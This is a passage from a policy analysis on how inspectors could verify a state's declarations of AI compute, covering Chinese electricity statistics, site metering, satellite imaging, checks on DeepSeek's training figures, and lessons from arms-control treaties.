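Outside estimates differ just as widely. *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* (Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the consultancy Rystad Energy, put data centres at 1.2% of Chinese demand in 2025. The Energy Institute, a professional body that publishes a yearly statistical review, gave China 26% of the world total, according to BOFIT's *Global energy demand continued to rise last year* (2026). The lowest estimate comes from the International Data Center Authority, a think tank, as reported in *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%* (Storrow, 2026).

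| Estimate for China, 2025 | TWh |
|---|---|
| Energy Institute | about 205 |
| NEA, all computing centres | 170 |
| Rystad Energy | about 124 |
| NEA, "internet data services" | about 78 |
| International Data Center Authority | 74 |

The highest estimate is 2.8 times the lowest. The same two organisations disagree by much less about the United States, where the International Data Center Authority put data centre electricity use at 256 TWh and the Energy Institute put it at nearly 313 TWh, according to McCarthy (2026).

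The estimates disagree partly because they count different things. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) explains that the Energy Institute includes cryptocurrency mining, while the IEA leaves it out. The Energy Institute's source also estimates consumption from installed capacity and an assumption about how heavily operators use it. That assumption matters a great deal in China. Rystad counted 32 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity there at the end of 2025. Its consumption figure implies an average load of about 14 GW, or 44% of that capacity, whereas the NEA's 170 TWh implies 61%.

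Older official figures were even less consistent. In *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*, Ye (2025) cited a Chinese report that data centres used 200 TWh in 2020 and later government figures of 77 TWh for 2022. Data centres did not cut their electricity use by more than 60% in two years while the industry was growing, so either the two figures covered different things or one of them was badly wrong.

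### Cooling and other overheads

An inspector who knows a site's total power still has to subtract the power used for cooling, lighting and other overheads. Operators measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses. MIIT gave a national average of 1.42 for June 2025, according to Huanqiu. At that ratio, a site drawing 142 megawatts (MW) uses 100 MW for computing.

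The average had been 1.54 a few years earlier, according to Ye. New large data centres must now reach 1.25, and those in the national computing hubs 1.2, so operators have a reason to report a low PUE. A cap on compute could instead give them a reason to report a high one. If a site drew 140 MW at a true PUE of 1.2 but the operator declared 1.4, the declared figures would imply 100 MW of computing when the true figure was 117 MW. An H100 and its share of the server draw roughly 1 kilowatt (kW) in heavy use, so the operator could pass off the electricity used by about 17,000 H100s as cooling. Inspectors could prevent this by metering the server halls separately.

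### One cluster in a national total

With China's average overheads included, each H100 needs about 1.4 kW. A cluster of 100,000 therefore draws 140 MW, or 1.2 TWh a year. China used 10,368 TWh in 2025, according to 中国信息报's *2025年全社会用电量首超10万亿千瓦时* (2026), so the cluster would use about 0.012% of the total.

No national statistic is accurate enough to reveal that. Even if the electricity total were wrong by only 0.17%, a hundredth of the error in the old coal figures, the error would be 17.6 TWh, enough to power fourteen such clusters. The cluster would change the last published digit of the NEA's monthly figure for internet data services by one.

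Growth in electricity use makes undeclared compute harder to find. The NEA expects computing centres to use about 800 TWh by 2030, an average increase of 126 TWh a year, which is roughly what a hundred clusters of this size would use. Rystad's forecast for 2030 is only 289 TWh. In *Energy demand from AI*, the IEA expects an increase of about 175 TWh between 2024 and 2030. Because these forecasts differ so much, an inspector could not treat faster growth than expected as a sign of undeclared compute.

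The same cluster would stand out in a small country. Ireland's Central Statistics Office publishes quarterly figures for metered electricity use by data centres, which totalled 7.66 TWh in 2025. Another 1.2 TWh would raise that by 16%.

National electricity use is also a poor check on China's published AI compute. Annual use of 170 TWh averages 19.4 GW, which could run almost 14 million H100s if data centres did nothing else. The official total for the end of 2025 was 1.61 million H100-equivalents. Rystad estimates that sites for AI and other high-performance computing make up 39% of capacity in 2026. That share of the electricity could still run 5.4 million H100s, so Beijing could have declared less than a third of its AI compute without contradicting the NEA's figure.

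### Meters and substations

Records for cities and individual sites are much more useful, and China's grid companies already have them. Data centres in Shenzhen used 273 million kilowatt-hours between 1 and 27 May 2026, according to Huanqiu, an average of about 420 MW. A new 140 MW cluster would raise that average by a third. There are also figures for districts, such as Guangming in Shenzhen, where data-centre use had risen by 85% in a year. An inspector could ask which buildings were responsible for the rise.

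An inspector would need to know which sites such a figure covers. China Southern Power Grid, which supplies five southern provinces, reported that electricity use by internet data services rose 55.1% in the first three quarters of 2026. Use at the several hundred data centres it monitors rose only 26.8%, according to Xinhua. New data centres outside the monitored group might explain the difference, or the company might have reclassified existing customers as internet data services. An inspector who received data only for the monitored group could miss the newest sites.

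Inspectors could repeat the balance test at a single substation, where a gap too small to notice in a provincial total would stand out. Suppose a substation sends out 200 MW to a factory and a data centre. The factory's meter shows 70 MW, the data centre declares 90 MW, and the lines lose 2 MW. That leaves 38 MW unaccounted for, enough to run about 27,000 H100s.

This test needs a meter at the substation as well as the operator's own. The substation's equipment also limits how much power a site can draw. Two transformers rated at 100 MW each cannot supply a 300 MW cluster for long. But operators install spare capacity for breakdowns and future growth, so the rating is only an upper limit on the site's sustained use.

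### Satellite and thermal images

Large AI sites are hard to hide from satellites. Traditional data centres draw 10–25 MW, while the largest AI centres can draw more than 100 MW, according to the IEA. A site of that size needs high-voltage lines, a substation and rows of cooling equipment. Epoch AI has used satellite images of the cooling units outside large data centres, most of them in the United States, to estimate how much power the sites can use. This method measures capacity, which may exceed actual use because a finished building with all its coolers in place may not have its chips yet.

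Heat is better evidence that a site is running, because a data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat that it must release. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American campaign group, published thermal images taken from an aircraft above xAI's data centre in Memphis. They showed heat from 33 of the 35 gas turbines supplying the site with power, although the city's mayor had recently said publicly that only 15 were running. But the campaigners knew exactly where to look and could fly over the site. A foreign government would need permission to fly over a data centre in China.

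Satellites can cover China without permission, but their images show less detail. The thermal sensors on the American Landsat satellites record squares 100 metres across, and the two newest satellites together pass over each place about every eight days. Some commercial sensors are much sharper. Cloud blocks all of them. Strong sunlight also delivers about 100 MW of heat to a ten-hectare site, almost as much as the cluster produces. Night images avoid the sunlight, but roof temperature is still a poor measure of power use because wind and evaporating water carry away much of the heat.

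A data centre inside a steelworks or next to a smelter would be hard to pick out because its neighbours also have substations, cooling towers and hot roofs. A cheat could also split the cluster across six to fourteen sites of traditional size, which could together draw 140 MW without any of them looking unusual. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make the cautious assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, inspectors would have to cover small data centres too.

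### Electricity that bypasses the grid

A site that generates its own power may use more electricity than the grid company's records show. Chinese operators rely mainly on the grid, according to Selvaraju and colleagues, but some have added their own supply. A China Mobile site in Qaidam has rooftop solar panels with a peak output of 122 MW and batteries that can deliver 75 MW for four hours. Solar panels produce nothing at night, so a cluster running around the clock would still need another source.

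Dedicated lines could carry more, and a declaration based only on grid sales could leave that electricity out. In Horinger, Inner Mongolia, a wind farm sends more than 0.7 TWh a year straight to data centres over its own line, according to Xinhua. That averages about 80 MW, enough for 57,000 H100s. Xinhua reported in October that regulators had approved 12 such projects for computing sites by the end of September 2026. These lines serve a policy of using more renewable power and are not a sign of concealment.

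An agreement should therefore require operators to declare all electricity that enters a site or is generated there, including power from batteries and emergency generators. Inspectors could check the wind farm's output against the data centre's meter. They could also look for generating equipment, since wind turbines, solar panels and gas turbines are easier to see than chips. Fuel deliveries would provide another record of any gas or diesel generation.

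### From megawatts to chips

An inspector converts a site's power into a number of chips by dividing it by the PUE and then by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server's power. The result depends on which chips the site uses. The H20 draws up to 400 watts and has 15% of an H100's speed. Nvidia's newer B200 draws about 1,000 watts and is almost 2.3 times as fast as an H100. The table assumes that server and cooling power rise in proportion to chip power.

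| What a 140 MW site is running | AI chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| H20s, at 0.8 kW each | 175,000 | 26,000 |
| H100s, at 1.4 kW each | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| B200s, at 2 kW each | 70,000 | 159,000 |
| Half H100s and half ordinary servers, by power | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary servers only | 0 | 0 |

The same electricity could support six times as much AI compute with B200s as with H20s, so a worldwide average can be badly wrong for a single site. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that Epoch AI estimated the world's AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents and needed over 10 GW. That is about 0.7 kW per H100-equivalent, so the 140 MW site would hold 200,000 H100-equivalents. For a Chinese site full of H20s, that estimate would be almost eight times too high.

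The conversion is more useful for testing a chip inventory than for replacing one. If an operator declares 100,000 H100s and nothing else, the site should draw about 140 MW when busy. A reading of 220 MW would mean the operator had left out some equipment or the cooling was extremely wasteful. A reading of 60 MW would be harder to interpret, because the chips might be idle or might not exist. Inspectors could find out which by visiting a random sample of racks.

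The same test gives a weak but reassuring result for the whole country. The NEA's figures imply that internet data services used about 2.5 TWh more in October 2026 than in October 2025, an average increase of 3.4 GW. China's official AI compute grew by about 1.56 million H100-equivalents in the year to September. If all the extra electricity went to those chips, each H100-equivalent used 2.2 kW, which is plausible for a mixture of newer and older models. The result is weak because half as much growth in compute would have given 4.4 kW, which is still below the 5.3 kW needed for an H100-equivalent made up of H20s.

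Electricity figures also raise doubts about one of the compute series. The hubs' reported AI compute rose about ninefold in the year to early 2026, which looked like a change in boundaries or method. According to the *People's Daily*, their electricity use for computing had grown by an average of 39.5% a year over three years. The comparison is inconclusive because AI might have started as a small share of that electricity, but it doesn't support a ninefold increase in hardware.

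### What the chips were doing

An accurate electricity declaration would put an upper limit on how much computing a site had done. It could not show what the computing was for, because 100,000 H100s could use about the same amount of power over three months whether they trained one very large model, trained a hundred small ones or answered users' questions. It also could not reveal chips that were switched off.

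Power readings taken every few seconds would offer some clues about whether a data center is serving users or training a model. Demand from users usually rises and falls over the day, while a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy together, often with sudden drops in power when they all pause. An operator could disguise either pattern by running other work in quiet periods or smoothing the load with batteries. An inspector could reasonably ask about an unusual pattern, but could not treat it as proof of an undeclared training run.

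Harack and colleagues similarly conclude that outside observation in general can show the broad shape of another state's investment in compute and power, but that learning in detail what the chips compute requires that state's cooperation.

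## Checking declared training runs

An inspector who wants to learn which models a developer trained, and with how much compute, has to start from the developer's own account. No Chinese agency publishes such accounts, but some Chinese companies do. The best known is DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model. Simple arithmetic shows that the compute it claims is physically plausible, but DeepSeek could have used twice as much and still passed the same test.

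### The arithmetic for DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips but the same calculating speed. The main stage of training took 2.664 million of those hours, or just under two months on 2,048 chips.

DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for any one token (a word or part of a word). Training on a token takes about six operations per active parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. DeepSeek said it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run needed 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

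Dividing the estimated number of operations by the declared 2.788 million chip-hours gives about 327 trillion operations per second for each chip, a third of its 16-bit peak of 989 trillion. A third is ordinary, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. DeepSeek did some of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, so only a result above 200% of the 16-bit peak would have proved the claim false.

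Epoch AI made the same check in early 2025 and got 23%, because it compared the speed with the 8-bit peak of a slower version of the H800. It found no evidence of underreporting and thought the reported hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design. V3 sends each token to eight of its 256 specialised parts, most of them on other chips. Epoch AI calculated that one stage of this traffic alone could have taken 11 days if all of it had used the slowest links. Such estimates could help an inspector work out how fast a particular run should have gone.

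In May 2025, DeepSeek published more detail in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, which reports that the 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days and 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly what the company had reported for the main stage. The paper also puts the chips' speed at 39–44% of their 16-bit peak. This is higher than the one-third given by the six-per-parameter rule because it includes operations that the rule leaves out. The match in chip-hours is reassuring, but DeepSeek supplied both sets of numbers.

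Outsiders can confirm the size of the model because DeepSeek published the model. Epoch AI multiplied the dimensions in its configuration file and accounted for 653 billion of the 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek is the only source for the number of training tokens. If the true number had been twice as high, the run would have needed twice as many operations, but the configuration file would not show the difference.

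### How much extra compute the check could miss

Even if the token count is right, the arithmetic allows a wide range of chip-hours. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed that H800s usually reach 15–35% of their peak speed in this kind of training. The table applies their range to V3.

| Chip-hours used | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|
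| 2.6 million | 35% |
| 2.8 million (DeepSeek's figure) | 33% |
| 4.2 million (DeepSeek's figure plus half) | 22% |
| 6.2 million | 15% |

An inspector who knew only the model's size and the number of tokens could not rule out any of these figures. The check catches a developer that reports impossible figures, but it is little use against one that understates its hours by a third.

A model's quality is an even poorer guide to the compute used to train it. Some people doubted DeepSeek's figure because V3 performed so well. Epoch AI pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 70B used about twice as much compute and did worse on tests, because it lacked several of V3's design improvements.

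### What the reported hours leave out

DeepSeek said its figure covered the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The company's later paper describes some of that work. Engineers tried each new technique on small models, then tuned it briefly at large scale before the full run. They tested 8-bit training on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. The reported hours also leave out any failed runs and any compute spent generating training data with other models.

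Companies usually spend more on other research and development compute than on the final training run. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on research and development compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models.

| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
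| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

If final runs made up the same share of DeepSeek's compute, 2.788 million chip-hours would imply a total of 12 million to 29 million. This estimate is rough because the percentages measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. The MiniMax figure also depends heavily on a guess about one video model, without which the company's share falls to about 12%.

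The spending totals for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax come from the documents they filed to list their shares in Hong Kong. These filings are a good outside check on a declaration, because a company that misleads investors about its costs risks prosecution. But the totals can still be incomplete. Z.ai's, for example, covers the compute it bought from other firms for research but not the hardware it owned.

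### The dispute over DeepSeek's resources

At $2 per chip-hour, V3's training run cost about $5.6 million. Newspapers rounded this to $6 million and often presented it as the cost of developing the model. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, objected that the training run was only a small part of the total cost. Their chip-research firm, SemiAnalysis, believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including roughly 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. It estimated that the servers had cost $1.6 billion and that running them cost another $944 million. DeepSeek shared the chips with the hedge fund that created it, High-Flyer, which also used them for trading.

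DeepSeek and SemiAnalysis could both be right. A run on 2,048 chips would have occupied 4% of the fleet SemiAnalysis describes for two months. The 20,000 H800s and H100s alone would provide 175 million chip-hours a year, enough for more than 60 runs the size of V3. A foreign official who used the V3 figure to judge what DeepSeek could do would therefore be badly wrong, even if every number in the company's report was true.

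DeepSeek's later paper gives a lower number. The network DeepSeek built for V3 could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but the company deployed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". This doesn't settle the matter, because DeepSeek may have had other clusters.

Nick Corvino went further than SemiAnalysis by doubting the figure for the run itself. In ChinaTalk's estimate of how much compute China's AI services need, Corvino raised DeepSeek's 2.788 million hours by half, to about 4.2 million, to account for "likely underreporting". Corvino reasoned that Chinese developers gain from low numbers, which make them look efficient and suggest they need fewer of the chips Washington restricts. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* also warned that the story a company wants to tell affects how it reports compute.

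The incentive is real, but it shows only in which direction the figure might be wrong. Corvino gave no measurement to support a factor of 1.5 rather than 1.2 or 3. The evidence slightly favours DeepSeek's own number, because to fake it the company would also have had to invent a consistent set of detailed timings five months later.

### Later disclosures about R1

DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning model by training V3 further, but at first gave no compute figure for this stage. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek left it out deliberately because it would have revealed how many chips the company had. Epoch AI estimated the main part of the extra training at 6.1 × 10^23 operations and the total cost at about $1 million. It had to guess how many answers the model generated at each step, and warned that this guess alone could make the estimate too high by a factor of two.

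In September 2025 DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, using 512 H800s, in an article in the journal *Nature* (Heise's *Deepseek-R1*). That is less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate. The article had been peer reviewed, but reviewers check whether a paper's claims are consistent and do not normally inspect the computers used. According to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*, some experts remained doubtful. In a supplement, DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, which it had used for early experiments. The V3 report had not mentioned them because it covered only the final run.

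### Evidence inside a finished model

A published model can contain evidence of the chips its developer used. Before training, a developer fills the model with random numbers, and the exact numbers depend partly on how the chip divides the work among its processor cores. Traces of these numbers survive training. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (Will DePue, Unemployment Labs, November 2026) describes a search for the chip and settings that would reproduce these traces.

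DePue found that six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell, Nvidia's latest generation at the time. Earlier models from the same companies matched the H100's generation. The method was correct for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The six Blackwell matches are very unlikely to be due to chance, because the best accidental match in a search of that size should reach about 8 standard deviations, and these scored between 49 and 1,385.

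The traces show which kind of chip created the starting numbers. A developer would normally train on the same kind of chip, but could use another. The traces do not show where the chips were or how the developer obtained them, so they cannot prove smuggling. A developer that knew about the test could evade it by creating the starting numbers on a different kind of chip or by keeping the model private.

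DePue also estimated how many chips each run needed, assuming that the chips ran at 35% of their peak speed. The estimate for V3 is 2,000–2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported. For the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best estimate is the same, but the range is 750 to 6,000. An inspector could therefore use a published model to challenge the declared type of chip, but could hardly use it to challenge the declared number.

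### Re-running parts of a declared run

An inspector needs the developer's records to test a declaration properly. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at a given point in training. An inspector can load one checkpoint, repeat the next stretch of training with the declared data and code, and check whether the result matches the following checkpoint.

The developer must not know in advance which stretches of training the inspector will choose. *OVIG* (2026) describes a scheme in which the developer first commits to the whole series of checkpoints. It could do this by handing over a hash of each one, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the file. A committee then repeats randomly chosen stretches, and the developer passes only if every repeat matches the original. Rounding differs slightly between chips, so even a repeat of honestly reported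 training may not match exactly, and the committee has to allow a margin. Too narrow a margin would fail honest developers, while too wide a margin would leave room for cheating.

If DeepSeek had saved a checkpoint every hour, the main stage of V3's training would have been divided into about 1,300 stretches. If 5% of them were false, for example because the developer had used undeclared data, inspectors would need to check 59 at random for a 95% chance of finding a false one, as with false racks. Repeating 59 hours of work on 2,048 chips would take about 121,000 chip-hours, or 4.5% of the main stage. A cluster of 256 similar chips could do it in about three weeks. The checkpoints would fill at least 1,700 terabytes, a large amount of storage but affordable for a company that trains such models.

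Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than cost. *OVIG* assumes that everyone can see the starting model, the data and the training method, the things a leading developer most wants to protect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore proposes repeating the work in a data centre that both sides trust. It argues that this could verify practically everything about a run, including the data and the model's design. Baker and colleagues describe clusters that can take in large amounts of information but send out only a short verdict, and they list building such clusters among the remaining tasks.

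Successfully repeating a declared training run shows that the declared computation produces the declared model, but not that the developer's other chips were idle during the original run or that the declared method was the fastest available.

### Logs from chips and networks

A developer could prepare a false set of checkpoints afterwards, so inspectors would also want records made while the chips were working. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of its memory, which holds a small piece of the model, and sign it with a secret key. The inspector would then test whether the declared run could have produced those pieces. The report rates the feasibility of such logging as medium and expects development to take one to five years.

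*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that runs a training job, hashes the data and the finished model, and signs a record that others can check for later changes. This work is at an early stage, and the prototype so far handles only simple models for tables and images. Anyone relying on the signature must also trust the platform that produced it.

Better logs might show how a developer trained a model as well as how much compute the training used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that secure records could show, for instance, whether a developer used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. How to do this without exposing trade secrets is still an open problem.

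Baker and colleagues compared the main sources of evidence about a declared training run. Security features inside the chips would reveal the most, but both sides would have to trust the manufacturer. Devices on the cables between chips could copy the traffic for analysis, and inspectors could add them to existing clusters. But nobody yet has a reliable way to prove from that traffic that a cluster did only the declared work. Power sensors on the chips are simpler but reveal less.

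Baker and colleagues judged that states could probably get around the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress. Whistleblower protections and staff interviews could start much sooner because they need no new technology. A large run involves many engineers, any of whom might talk. But Baker and colleagues did not know how well these measures would work against a state that chose its staff for loyalty.

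### Accounting for every chip-hour

Inspectors could use another balance test to look for undeclared runs on the same chips. A cluster of 2,048 chips provides 17.9 million chip-hours a year. V3 took 2.8 million, so DeepSeek would have had to account for the other 15.1 million, enough for five more runs of that size.

The developer could assign those hours to experiments, other models, customers' requests, repairs or idle time. Each entry needs its own evidence. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that inspectors verify declared inference and ordinary computing as well as training. Otherwise a developer could list a secret training run as six months of chatbot traffic. Inspectors could check entries for idle time against the power readings.

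False claims of inefficiency are harder to detect. In the earlier example, 101,000 H100s trained for 90 days at 40% of their rated speed and completed about 3 × 10^26 operations. If the chips could reach 50%, they would finish the same run in 72 days. The developer could still declare a 90-day run and use the other 18 days for something else. At 50% of rated speed, those 18 days would allow nearly 8 × 10^25 operations, more than 20 times what V3 needed.

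Re-running a sample would not expose this, because the declared work would be genuine. The inspector would have to predict how fast that model should train on that cluster, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. They also want tests for code and data designed to fool a partial re-run. Until such methods exist, timed records from the chips would be the best protection, since they would show when each stretch of training took place.

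### Splitting and relabelling

A rule that limits single runs gives developers a reason to redefine what a run is. Suppose an agreement bans any run above 10^26 operations. A developer that wants to use 3 × 10^26 operations could train a model to just under the limit, save it, and declare a "new" run that starts from the saved copy. It could reach its total in four runs, and each declaration would be correct.

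Training DeepSeek's R1 cost $294,000, which corresponds to about 147,000 chip-hours at $2 each. V3, the model it started from, had already taken 2.788 million chip-hours. Declaring R1 as a separate run could look natural, but the declaration would cover only 5% of the compute behind the model, even though nobody at DeepSeek was trying to evade a limit.

An agreement should therefore count all the training a model has received since it was a set of random numbers, including training under other names or by other companies. Inspectors could check whether the first checkpoint of every supposedly new model was random. DePue's method may also help. It showed that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1-Pro had the same starting numbers as Kimi K3, which suggests that the company may have just trained the older model further.

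Developers can also relabel compute to keep it out of the declared total. As Denain and Wu note, people who discuss compute thresholds often mean the final run, so a developer could call its early training "experiments". It could also have one model write training data for another and declare the compute used to write it as inference. Sometimes the model that writes the data belongs to a foreign company. Denain and Wu cite a statement by Anthropic that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. The compute that produced those answers would not appear in any Chinese declaration.

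A rule that counted all experiments and generated data would close these gaps, but it would also cover a lot of harmless work and require far more inspection. A limit on each developer's total compute would be easier to check, because the inspector could rely mainly on the chip-hour balance, but it would also restrict companies that use most of their chips to serve customers.

Small evasions can also add up. A developer could hide 9 × 10^25 operations in the unexplained hours of a declared cluster and another 9 × 10^25 somewhere else. Each amount is below a limit of 10^26, but the total is nearly twice the limit. Baker and colleagues suggest halving the threshold that inspectors apply to each part, which works for two hiding places. With four, inspectors would have to cut the threshold to a quarter.

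Any fixed limit will also weaken as training methods improve. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that developers need only a quarter as much compute each year to reach the same level of ability. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train when the agreement was signed would take about 6 × 10^24 two years later.

### Runs on undeclared chips

All of these checks except the search of published models start from chips the inspector knows about. A developer that trains on undeclared chips would not have to hand over those runs' checkpoints, explain their logs or account for their chip-hours, and it could still submit perfect records for its declared clusters.

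There may be plenty of such chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. A run like V3 would need very few of them. Its 2,048 H800s would draw about 3 megawatts with cooling, too little to stand out in a satellite image or a city's electricity figures. A run of 3 × 10^26 operations would be much harder to hide, but inspectors would still have to find the building before they could investigate what had happened inside.

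## How much weight a state's own report can carry

Compute declarations would resemble arms-control declarations more than coal or GDP figures, because a state would submit them to a rival government as part of an agreement. At least one government has mostly told the truth under one arms-control treaty while lying under another. A declaration of compliance is almost worthless as evidence by itself, because a cheating state would make the same one, but inspectors can do little without it.

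### Are economic statistics the right comparison?

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect a banned data centre or training run. One is to monitor electricity use. As a precedent, the paper notes that economists have used gaps between GDP and energy use to argue that China exaggerated its growth.

That is a precedent for a method of checking. The statistics are more limited as evidence about whether to trust a state's own report, because most of the proven lies in them came from mayors, provincial leaders and firms deceiving the central government. If a treaty declaration were deliberately false, the central government would probably be the one lying. The statistics are therefore a better guide to honest mistakes and local falsification than to central concealment.

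A state's economic statistics can be a poor guide to the accuracy of its treaty declarations, as the Soviet Union shows. According to official figures, Soviet national income grew about ninetyfold between 1928 and 1985. In 1987 the economist Grigory Khanin and the journalist Vasily Selyunin put the true growth at six- or sevenfold. An American official who judged Soviet missile declarations by that record would have rejected them, although they were mostly accurate.

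### One government, two treaties

In December 1987 the Soviet Union and the United States signed the INF Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side declared how many it had and where they were, and inspectors from the other side visited the sites and watched the missiles being destroyed. The Soviet Union eliminated 1,846. Its declaration left out several dozen missiles of a banned type that it had given to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. When these missiles were revealed in 1990, Moscow said it had handed them over before signing.

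By contrast, the Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and has no inspections. Its weapons programme had tens of thousands of staff. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed tainted meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

The germ-weapons programme was still running while American inspectors were counting missiles, so a change of leader cannot explain the difference. Inspections probably explain part of it. But governments accept inspections more readily when they have already decided to comply, and by 1987 the Soviet leadership wanted to get rid of the missiles.

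Mauricio Baker, who later led the RAND paper on AI agreements, reviewed the wider nuclear record in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He found that the strongest verification systems had no known major failures, while weaker ones missed some serious violations. The record leaves out violations that nobody discovered, so "no known failures" is weaker evidence than it sounds. Nuclear material is also rare and radioactive, which makes it easier to track than chips.

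### False declarations and a true one

Inspectors checked the details of a North Korean declaration and found that it was false. In 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990. Plutonium decays into another element, americium, at a known rate, so a sample shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. The agency's samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, but did not show how much it had. When the agency asked to see two waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

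Iraq's undeclared enrichment programme, by contrast, went undetected through years of inspections because inspectors concentrated on the sites Iraq had declared. According to Baker, this approach repeatedly missed secret facilities in other countries too, although all these weapons programmes ended or were discovered before they produced a bomb. The IAEA then gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites.

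A state that has made false reports may still tell the truth. In December 2002 Iraq declared, in a submission of about 12,000 pages, that it no longer had banned weapons. The United States and Britain did not believe it and invaded the following March, and their search teams found no stockpiles. Iraq had lied in earlier declarations and obstructed inspectors. Harack and colleagues cite research suggesting that Saddam Hussein did this because he feared inspections would reveal secrets about his security forces that foreign powers could use to attack his regime. A foreign official might similarly misread a Chinese refusal to open a military data centre.

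### China's record in treaty reporting

China's nuclear record offers little evidence about its honesty. As one of the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, China does not have to open all its nuclear sites to inspectors. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor lists China's safeguards agreement as a "voluntary offer", under which China chooses the civilian sites that the IAEA may inspect, and says that China has partially accepted the agency's wider powers. The other four states have voluntary agreements too. Since inspectors cannot test whether China's list of sites is complete, the absence of a known violation is weak evidence of compliance.

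The plutonium reports are more informative. In the late 1990s China and eight other states agreed to report their civilian plutonium every year. These reports matter because separated plutonium from a civilian plant can also be used in weapons. China reported holding 13.8 kilograms at the end of 2010 and 40.9 kilograms at the end of 2016, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries*. It sent the 2016 report in September 2017 (IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017)) and submitted none for 2017–2023.

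Even before China's reports stopped, they omitted the amount of plutonium in used reactor fuel, which other countries included, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *China declared no civilian plutonium in 2008 and 2009* (2011) noted. Nobody can use that plutonium in a weapon until a plant separates it from the fuel, but the figure would show how much such a plant could eventually produce.

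China stopped reporting its plutonium stock as the figure was becoming more important. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so the last declared stock would have been enough for about five. Former US officials from opposing parties warned in New Paradigms Forum's *China's Quest for a Huge, Weapons-Usable Plutonium Stockpile* that two civilian reactors under construction could give China another 1,440 kilograms, 35 times the last declared stock. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation estimated that China's civilian plants could supply plutonium for about 100 warheads a year in the 2020s and 200 a year from the 2030s, if Beijing ignored the political risks.

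These figures describe what China could do, and none of these sources shows that it has diverted civilian plutonium or reported a false amount. Beijing may have stopped reporting because it wanted to hide a growing stock, or because it saw no benefit in giving rivals information it did not have to share. Outside estimates are too rough to replace the missing declarations. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates China's military plutonium at 2.9 tonnes, give or take 0.6 tonnes. That 1.2-tonne range is almost 30 times the amount in China's last civilian declaration.

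China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the country has strictly observed the Biological Weapons Convention and has filed its yearly declarations since 1988. The US State Department believes that China had an offensive biological weapons programme until at least the late 1980s and never mentioned it in those declarations. China denies ever having one. More than three decades of declarations have not resolved the disagreement, and there are no inspectors to settle it.

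### American figures

Chinese officials would face the same problem with an American declaration. The US government publishes no national total for AI compute, so they would have to rely on company accounts and estimates by researchers such as Epoch AI. China is more open in that it does publish totals, although these have the format and coverage problems described earlier.

American AI companies have also become more secretive. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* urges their employees to push the companies to resume publishing details such as training compute, data and model design. It argues that leading companies in the US and China already understand most of the general technical picture, so publishing it probably wouldn't change the balance between them. A company's exact training methods would be harder to share.

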